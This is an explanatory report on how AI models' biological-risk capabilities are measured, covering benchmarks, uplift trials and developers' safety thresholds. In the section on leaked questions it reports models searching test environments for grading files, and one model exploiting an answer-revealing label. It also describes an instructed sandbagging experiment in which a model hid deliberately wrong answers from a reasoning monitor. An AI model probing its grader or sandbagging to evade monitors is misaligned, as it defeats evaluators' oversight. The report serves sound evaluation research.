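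Experts often answer only some of the questions, which makes comparisons between a model and individual experts unreliable. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the VCT. On SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge, it outscored all but one expert, who had answered only two questions.

Small comparison groups cause a similar problem. On one of its laboratory tests, OpenAI compares its models with the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists, which depends largely on the third- and fourth-best scores. If either of those scientists had not taken part, the 80th-percentile score could have moved by several points.

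Some model reports, such as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, omit human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the only human scores available for the VCT came from a harder format than the one Gemini took, so that comparison favors the model.

### How much of a difference is noise?

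A test is reliable if it gives much the same score when repeated with another run, another marker or a comparable set of questions. SecureBio scored GPT-5.5 at 52.0% on the VCT, plus or minus 0.3 points, over at least ten runs. That is excellent repeatability, but the test could still be measuring the wrong thing. The 0.3-point margin also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is larger.

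If the questions are a sample of those evaluators might have asked, a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions. If a model scored 60% on a test of that length, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/33), or about 17 points, so the model's ability on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%.

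Comparing two models is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. If each model scored around 60% on its own set of 33 questions, the scores would need to differ by about 24 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same questions helps, because neither can then benefit from an easier set. Even in the most favourable case, where the better model correctly answers every question the other does and some others, it would need to be ahead by six questions, or 18 points, for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level. A newer model that scores 66% when its predecessor scored 60% is ahead by only two questions, so the difference would not be significant.

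The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. GPT-5.5's score of 52% on the 322-question VCT has a margin of about 5.5 points. The nine-point gap between o1 and o3 is large enough to be convincing on a test of that length.

Repeating a test doesn't always show which model is best. Reflection ran each model three times on SecureBio's 100-question human pathogen test, and Beam came first with 61%. The next four models were within one point of it, or about three of the 300 answers each model gave. Beam's lead is therefore little evidence that it is more capable than those four. However, all 13 models scored far above the expert comparison score of 31%, by more than noise could plausibly explain.

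Publishing no margin of error, or only the variation between runs, can lead readers to see a ranking where there may be none. In 2025 the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for its VCT results, but the o3 and Opus 4 reports did not.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

A model that has seen the answers during training can score well without having the ability. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can include published tests. SecureBio keeps some questions private and regularly checks whether models do worse on these than on those it has shared. It also puts canary strings, which are unique pieces of text, into its test files so that it can search for leaks. It doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores, so that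 nobody can train a model to pass particular questions.

Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from judging it. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the Opus 4 report whether the 33 private questions required reasoning or only recall. They suggest publishing one example question, redacted if necessary, which would tell readers a lot about the test with very little contamination.

Testing software can also reveal information about the answers. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, models had to work out which of five candidate designs would succeed, without being told how many would. Some trial versions of GPT-6 Astra worked out that exactly one would, because a label in the testing software included "single_true".

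Models sometimes look for such clues. Reflection's staff read the reasoning that models produced during a set of computer-based tasks and found that several discussed how the grader might work. Some, including Beam, searched the test environment for files that might contain marking criteria or expected answers. They found nothing useful, and GLM-5.2, which hardly did this, got full marks. The behaviour didn't distort the scores in this case, but it might have if the environment had contained such a file.

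A model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a public multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, whereas it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment shows, and OpenAI acknowledges, that the company would have trouble noticing if a model sandbagged of its own accord. It is not evidence that these models do so, because they were following instructions.

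### When a low score rules something out

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test is sensitive and the testers elicited the model well. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and a model without it would score low 95% of the time. If a model with the capability would score low only 5% of the time, a low score reduces the chance that the model has it to 5%. But if a poor set-up would make a model with the capability score low 60% of the time, a low score reduces the chance only to 39%.

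Giving a test to people known to have the ability is one way to check its sensitivity. Working virologists average about 22% on the VCT, so a model that scored 15% might still have as much knowledge as some of them. The VCT is therefore much better at showing that a model has expert knowledge than that it lacks it. An easy test is more useful for ruling a capability out, because a model that fails questions far simpler than the real task very probably can't do the real task, provided it answered as well as it could.

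In the test with five candidate designs, a random pick would be right a fifth of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored zero. The newer model probably didn't know less than its predecessor, and the result may reflect how it approached a question with an unknown number of right answers.

Even well-designed tests of similar skills can give different results. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests related to practical laboratory work. With refusals counted as correct, the model beat the expert mark on three, but on the fourth it scored 45% against a mark of 54%. The fourth test required written answers, but so did one of the tests the model passed. That test was based on unpublished procedures, while the fourth was based on well-known published ones, so neither format nor familiarity explains the lower score. A company that had run only the fourth test could have reported that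 its model fell short of the experts. OpenAI had all four results and, as a precaution, treated the model as able to give novices meaningful help.

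## How can models trained on biological data be tested?

Evaluators can't use the Virology Capabilities Test on most biological AI models, because these models take in and return sequences or structures, not sentences. Question-based tests can't be extended to models with this kind of output, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US government's AI Safety Institute.

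Refusal tests also don't carry over well to models trained on biological data. *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design* describes a test with benign, ambiguous and malicious design requests. In a pilot, a protein design model refused none of them, which was predictable because current models of this type have no mechanism for refusing. Its designs scored as about equally plausible for all three groups of requests.

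Some chatbots can also write biological sequences. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a benchmark on which language models' refusals poorly predicted the risk scores of the proteins they generated. Evaluators therefore have to examine the sequences as well as the conversation.

### Reusing performance benchmarks

Biologists already use benchmarks to compare models and check whether their predictions reflect biological insight, as Allueva y Álava explains in *Benchmarking* (2026), an article for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. In one common type of benchmark, a model predicts how changes to a protein will affect its function, and evaluators compare the predictions with existing laboratory measurements.

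Suppose a laboratory has ranked five variants of a cheesemaking enzyme by how well they curdle milk. A model's predicted ranking has the third variant in the right place but swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. A common score for such predictions is the rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's predicted and measured ranks. Here it is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guesses average 0.

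The Johns Hopkins Center wants evaluators to reuse such benchmarks to assess safety. Predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins is a dual-use ability, so the same score indicates how much a model might help legitimate or malicious users. Developers know these tests and already have a reason to run them. The measurements are already available in a public collection of 217 datasets.

The Center gives the example of a protein model whose developers compared two versions, one trained without data on potentially concerning viruses. That version did worse on viral proteins but not unduly worse on others. The benchmark therefore measured a safeguard, the removal of data, as much as a capability.

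Evo 2, a model that predicts and generates DNA, is a larger example. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi and colleagues (2026) trained it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs but left out viruses that infect human cells. This made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at making other predictions about them, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models.

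DNA has four letters, so a model that had learned nothing useful about a genome would give the correct next letter a probability of about one in four. An evaluator can measure how much a model improves on this probability for viruses excluded from its training data and for other organisms. BioNews reported in *Evo 2 marks first year* that Evo 2 returned only random DNA when users prompted it for the excluded viruses.

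These results are good evidence about Evo 2 as its developers released it, but weaker evidence about what it could become, because anyone can download the model and train it further. Removing data from training is an effective and selective safeguard for open protein models but may not last after release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which offers a framework for testing genomic models, noted a lack of research on how further training changes their risks.

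Reused benchmarks also leave gaps. Developers have little reason to include abilities with mainly harmful uses in their performance tests, so safety evaluators have to write their own tests for them. The Center acknowledges that some capabilities of concern will need new criteria.

### Whether a design works

Prediction benchmarks compare a model's outputs with the results of completed experiments. No such results exist for a newly designed protein or genome, so only laboratory tests can establish whether it works. Software can estimate whether the design looks right.

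An earlier study used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern but relied only on computer predictions to assess the results. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign safe proteins, then made and tested the redesigned proteins in a laboratory. The tools could produce proteins with a predicted structure similar to the original's, but these did not necessarily keep the original's activity. An evaluator who relied on predicted structure alone would have overstated what the tools could do.

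Evaluators can often guess what a sequence does from its resemblance to known sequences, but this evidence is weaker for more novel designs. *From prompts to genomes* argues that the case for laboratory validation is therefore stronger for these designs.

Ikonomova and colleagues report that testing a model's designs in the laboratory takes significant time, technical skill and resources, even with safe proteins. A small trial can also easily miss a real ability. Suppose that 2% of a model's designs for a harmless enzyme work. A laboratory that tested 50 would have a 36% chance of finding no working design (0.98⁵⁰), and it would need to test 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

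Testing a dangerous design experimentally would itself be hazardous, because evaluators would have to make the thing they hope nobody will make. The result that told them most about the model, a dangerous design that works, would also be the most hazardous to have in a laboratory.

### Harmless proxies

Evaluators therefore need a proxy, such as the safe proteins in that study, that predicts the capability of concern without adding a hazard. These two requirements conflict, because the more closely a task resembles the dangerous one, the more likely it is to produce something harmful. Publication must not add a hazard either, since a method that someone perfects on a safe protein might also work on a dangerous one.

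The evidence on removing training data shows that a safe protein can be a poor proxy for a dangerous one. A model trained without data on human viruses may do well on a safe protein and badly on a viral one, so the proxy would overstate its capacity for harm. If a later version included the missing data, the capability of concern might increase while the score on the safe protein hardly changed, and an evaluator who used only that proxy would miss the increase.

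Evaluators can partly check a proxy against published measurements. If models that do well on the proxy also tend to do well on existing data about viral proteins, the proxy probably measures a relevant ability. This comparison requires no new experiments, but it can't show that either score predicts success at designing something new.

Viruses that infect bacteria are another proxy, and the evidence here has changed quickly. Frosst, Hooker and their co-authors (2024) found research on AI and biological risk "nascent, often speculative in nature", and judged that it showed no immediate risk from the biological tools of the time. Genome models have since designed working viruses that infect bacteria, but this doesn't show that they could design ones that infect people, because a virus also has to suit its host.

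Developers of general-purpose models use harmless proxies too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately, and considers the two together a useful proxy for scientific creativity that could have dangerous results. In another test, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test, so the answers are unlikely to have leaked, but the sample is small.

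### How many tools cause concern?

Testing every biological model in a laboratory would be impossible, so some researchers begin by reading what developers have published. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 state-of-the-art tools in their Global Risk Index. They put 13 in a Red category for high concern and 15 in an Amber category for case-by-case assessment, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The ratings are based on how relevant a tool's capabilities are to misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. The index does not name the tools.

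The Johns Hopkins Center calls this approach review-based because it does not require testing a model's outputs. It is quick and creates little hazard, but it goes out of date and depends on developers' own descriptions, which may exaggerate or omit abilities. RAND is building an observatory that will assess new tools as they appear, publish summaries and share details with trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator for rating their own models, though RAND does not intend it as a safety certificate.

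Epoch AI checked 1,196 models for safeguards, not dangerous abilities, and found that 3.2% had any documented safeguard. More than half of those were frontier language models. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%, or roughly 17 models. About two-thirds of these used safety techniques applied after the main training, and about a third were trained on filtered data.

The two surveys can't be combined to estimate how many dangerous models lack protection. RAND Europe and its partner chose advanced tools, so the 23% they marked Red can't be applied to Epoch AI's much broader list. Nearly half the models on that list are for designing proteins or small molecules, and many of these may need no safeguard. Epoch AI may also have undercounted the models with safeguards, because its staff checked by hand every model recorded as having one but relied on an AI system's reading of the papers for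 most of the others.

### A standard set of tests

The Johns Hopkins Center proposed that the AI Safety Institute develop a standard set of tests for the most concerning capabilities. A government body or another third party would supply the tests, so that each university group would not have to invent its own. The Center wanted pandemic-level capabilities tested first. It also asked for ways to measure whether safeguards work and for tools that detect highly sensitive biological data in a training set.

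A review would first select the models to test, choosing those whose developers claimed a capability of concern, those trained on highly sensitive data and those trained with a great deal of computing power. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's capabilities are closely tied to the type of data used in training, which supports the second criterion.

As a first step, the Center recommended using the existing benchmark on viral proteins to test models that can generate sequences or structures. With a common suite, all developers would face the same tests, and the suite's owner could update them in one place. The Center concedes that automated testing of so many kinds of model remains a challenge. For example, a genome model and a model that predicts how a drug binds to a protein have different output formats, so a standard may have to be a common procedure with different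 tasks for each family of models.

Publishing the results would also create a risk, because a ranking of open models by a dangerous ability would be most useful to people who want to misuse them. The Center wants secure computing arrangements to be developed alongside the tests. Epoch AI already removes safeguard information from its public database and shares it on request with people who have a legitimate interest.

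### Testing before an open release

A company that sells access to a chatbot can change it after release, but a university group can't change the copies that others have made of its model. About 58% of the models in Epoch AI's database come with open code for running them, and only 3.8% are available solely through an interface that the developer controls. Few academic groups are likely to have a biosecurity team, and most have no commercial launch that would naturally prompt a safety review.

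Testing a model when a journal publishes the paper can be too late. The developers of Evo 2 released it as a preprint in February 2025, according to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, and *Nature* published the paper in March 2026. A test required by the journal would have come after a year of public use. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes that evaluators test models during an embargo before public release and account for what a model could gain from additional data.

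It is also unclear which models evaluators should test. About one in five models in the database is an adaptation of an existing one, and the original developer can't predict every adaptation. Evaluators who test only the original could miss an ability that a later group adds, but testing every adaptation would take much more work.

Bettelheim and Owens reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026) that developers often skip even basic safety assessments, and that researchers from several universities said other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate this.

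### When an agent operates the tools

Using a specialist model means choosing a suitable one, preparing its inputs, often writing code and interpreting technical output. AI agents can already do some of this for a user, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The Forum warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test each separately.

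Evaluators therefore need to test the agent with its tools connected and score the whole task, including whether it chose the right tool and noticed a bad result. They can't test every combination. Five agents and the 57 tools in the index make 285 pairs, or 7,980 combinations if each agent uses two tools together. Review-based ratings could help evaluators decide which combinations to test first.

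Safeguard evaluations also have to change. The Forum considers protections inside individual tools unlikely to be enough on their own, and notes that signs of misuse may be spread across many actions rather than appear in one exchange. A test that examines only the user's first request could miss these signs.

Some developers of biological tools publish a description of their work but restrict the tool itself to approved users. NTI calls this managed access. Its framework, listed in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, combines risk levels, tiers of access and checks on users' legitimacy. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, found that coding agents could rebuild selected functions of some published biological tools, but none clearly reproduced the most complex tool tested. Restricting access to a tool may therefore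 offer less protection than it once did, and developers may need to be more careful about what they publish.

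## Do high test scores mean that people can do more in a laboratory?

By 2025, leading language models outscored virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialities. Someone who uses such a model still has to ask it the right questions, notice when it is wrong and do the physical work. So far, uplift studies have found that models give novices large gains on test questions, but gains in their laboratory work have been hard to detect.

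### Studies of written work

The first controlled studies appeared in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people draw up attack plans. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. People with the first model scored slightly lower than the internet-only group and people with the second scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results reflected both the models' knowledge and their safeguards.

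OpenAI published its own study of GPT-4 the same month, using a research-only version with weaker guardrails. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet.

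Anthropic later reported bigger differences. Its planning trials compared written plans from people using Claude with those from people using only the internet. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the internet-only group, and the group with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. In a 2026 trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, which Anthropic published alongside Claude Mythos Preview, those with AI averaged 0.64 of the available marks, significantly more than the internet-only group's 0.37. The experts also worked much faster with AI, according to the magazine article *Bio hazards* (2026). But all their plans contained critical errors that would have made them fail in a real experiment.

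These ratios don't show whether Claude was becoming more helpful, because they depend on the control group as well as the model. The 2026 scores give a ratio of 1.73, lower than the one for Opus 4.5. But when the control group averages 37%, even perfect plans would score only 2.7 times as high.

Epoch AI found a puzzling threshold in Anthropic's report on Opus 4. The control group in one trial averaged 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, which would be 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the marking scheme or the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether any model could reach the threshold.

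*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the largest measured gain. Researchers gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

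However, the models often did better alone than with a novice operating them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28% and the experts scored 22%. *Bio hazards* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, which explains some of the gap.

The design had weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, and ten of them alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of being randomly assigned. On one task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, which probably made the measured benefit smaller. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to account for an effect this large. Novices can get expert-level answers from these models, though they don't make use of the models' full ability.

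### A trial in a real laboratory

The few earlier hands-on studies were either short or limited to about ten people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

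Participants worked without guidance on five harmless laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the other group. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

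The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build such models, funded the trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics. Each funder had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. The board reviewed the findings for hazards before publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* had announced this review in advance.

The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began: the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

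| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference on task A came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, that difference was significant (80% against 63%). This result is weaker evidence because it is one positive result among several comparisons and because AI access may have influenced who kept attending.

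On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was exactly 6.6%, the AI group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every step and anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. They still suggest that AI helped people get further before they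 failed.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. Nobody could attempt task C without passing task A, so anyone who passed B and C had completed all three core tasks. If success on B had been unrelated to success on C, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have passed both. The actual shares were 5% and 7%. The average result for all novices may therefore be a poor guide to what the most able novices can do, and they matter more when the worry is that one person will succeed.

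Most specialists had expected a bigger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists gave median forecasts of 30% and 40%, which were less accurate than the forecasts of people chosen only for their forecasting record.

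### Why knowledge didn't become success

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. This includes manual skill, which a written benchmark can't test. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done.

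Researchers disagree about how strong this barrier is. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse, because some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. Its designers had expected task A to be difficult because people usually learn such work from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group passed it. Tasks B and C, however, remained very hard for both groups.

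The models also gave bad advice. In the AI group, 60 people started task B and only 12 completed it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choices beforehand, so poor technique seemed to explain most of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for SecureBio and RAND, and found that only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked.

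Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The others might not have reached 41% even with better advice, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful workers. Still, many participants failed at something that required no manual skill, and the models had often given them wrong advice.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice who needs the help is poorly equipped to notice these errors. Experts can be misled too. Anthropic's evaluators found that the model often encouraged unworkable ideas that experts proposed.

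Small differences in accuracy compound over a long task. If a task requires five correct decisions and a user follows all the model's advice, raising the model's accuracy on each decision from 80% to 95% raises the chance of getting all five right from 33% to 77%. A modest improvement on a test could therefore make a large difference to users, provided they can also do the physical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report in their reanalysis that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is possible, but they compared models' answers, and only a trial can show what novices would do with better answers.

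Participants may also have used the models poorly. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs. But heavier users did no better on task A, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, so this doesn't show that practice with AI is useless. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without AI grew more confident that it would have helped.

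Benchmarks also tend to present a well-defined problem, whereas a person in a laboratory has to decide which problem to solve. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that benchmarks built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

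Finally, a trial takes so long that the models it tests are out of date when the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025 and published in February 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and employed one of the trial's authors, counted four frontier models launched while the study ran. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, so a trial of this length cannot inform the first decision to release it.

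MATS's *Active Site*, a page from a research training programme, describes Active Site's plan to repeat the trial with novices in 2026, with chat records, notebooks and task results. No findings had appeared by early December. After learning the first trial's outcome, the forecasters expected only 7% of participants with AI access to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. The reanalysis, which came after that forecast, gives some reason to expect a higher figure.

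### Two readings of a null result

On a reassuring reading, mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. About 95% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and models without the usual filters. The pooled estimate also makes an average effect above about 2.6 times unlikely. The forecasters had given a median 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, although 30 of them left their estimates unchanged and nine raised theirs.

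The worrying interpretation is that AI did help, but the trial had too little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) to show it. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. A result with no significant difference would therefore be expected whether AI made no difference or nearly doubled the success rate. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

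The trial's conditions could also have hidden a benefit. Participants could not study the tasks or use the models outside their sessions, whereas a determined person could work for much longer. Before the results appeared, Epoch AI had warned that short studies could underestimate uplift for this reason, and that motivation could also matter. It also noted ways that studies could overestimate uplift. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a malicious person would have to find, and they simplified some of the work and tested each part separately.

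For beginners using mid-2025 models, the evidence better supports the reassuring reading, at least for large effects. That reading is a poor basis for decisions about models released in late 2026, which may give better advice, or about people who already have training. The five successes in the internet group also matter. Luca Righetti, another co-author of the trial, warned in *Bio hazards* against dismissing the fact that any novices succeeded.

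### What a score can support

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a model that does badly on a relevant benchmark probably adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because no benchmark reproduces the complications of real work. Benchmarks nevertheless made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Despite this ambiguity, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution.

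In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) examines how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner compared the laboratory trial with the study of test questions and concluded that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. If trained staff or an automated laboratory carried out a novice's AI-assisted design, the novice's lack of laboratory skill would matter much less, and Turner wants researchers to test that arrangement next.

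Even the better benchmarks rest on the assumption that their tasks matter outside the test. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks on which models have recently improved only as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Controlled trials can check this by measuring whether models that do better on those tasks also help people more.

A standard should therefore limit what a developer may conclude from each kind of evidence. A high benchmark score supports the claim that a model can supply expert-level answers and is a good reason to investigate further or add precautions, but it doesn't support a claim that novices can now do the laboratory work. A developer who claims that a model does or doesn't provide uplift should support that claim with a controlled study and specify the users, the models and the resources available to the comparison group.

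The standard should also require developers to report success rates for both groups, with a margin of error, because a ratio alone can mislead. If a study finds no significant difference, developers should state the smallest effect it had a good chance of detecting. They should also choose measures of partial progress in advance, because completion rates near zero show little about how far participants got.

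A shortage of skilled staff limits such studies more than money does. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology benchmark, but the trial took four people more than a year. Trials of experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Such trials could, however, help settle whether AI helps experts or novices more.

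Trials could also make cheaper tests more informative. Active Site hopes to build a simulated laboratory from its participants' records, check it against physical experiments and use it to test each new model. If the simulation predicted the results of later trials, evaluators would have a quick test with a known relationship to what people can do. The relationship between test scores and what people can do is currently too uncertain to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive a common minimum threshold from the expected harm of misuse, but found too little biological evidence to support one.

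## Where should a threshold lie, and what should crossing it trigger?

A developer has to decide whether to release a finished model even though nobody knows how well its test scores predict what it would help people do in a laboratory. Many leading developers therefore publish thresholds in advance, along with the safeguards or restrictions that crossing them should trigger. Twelve companies had done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded their policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The companies differ in whom they worry about, how much harm they consider and what they compare a model with.

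### The published thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the newest of the three best-known policies, and its version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's threshold comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two biological thresholds and Google DeepMind has one. All five also cover chemical weapons.

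| Threshold | Who gets the help | Harm | Baseline in the wording | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None | Filters, vetted access and security, at a level called ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Sufficient safeguards before release |
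| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None | General release only once the company accepts a case that its safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic, upper | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Events comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | At least ASL-3, covering more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
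| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work alone | A highly dangerous new threat | None | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

The lower tiers describe much the same situation, in which someone without specialist training gets enough help to cause harm by known means. Anterola and colleagues therefore think that a common lower threshold is achievable in principle, but they warn that the tiers agree only in wording. A trained biologist with no budget, for example, is a low-resourced actor but not a novice. The companies also have no shared measure of "significant", "meaningful" or "severe". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, notes that the company's two frameworks may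 define catastrophic risk differently.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose each generation of models raises a novice's chance of success by 30% over the last. No single step looks large, but by the fifth generation the chance is 3.7 times the original (1.3⁵). This increase would be visible against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses, but not against one that moves with the competition. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to their rivals could all weaken their standards together.

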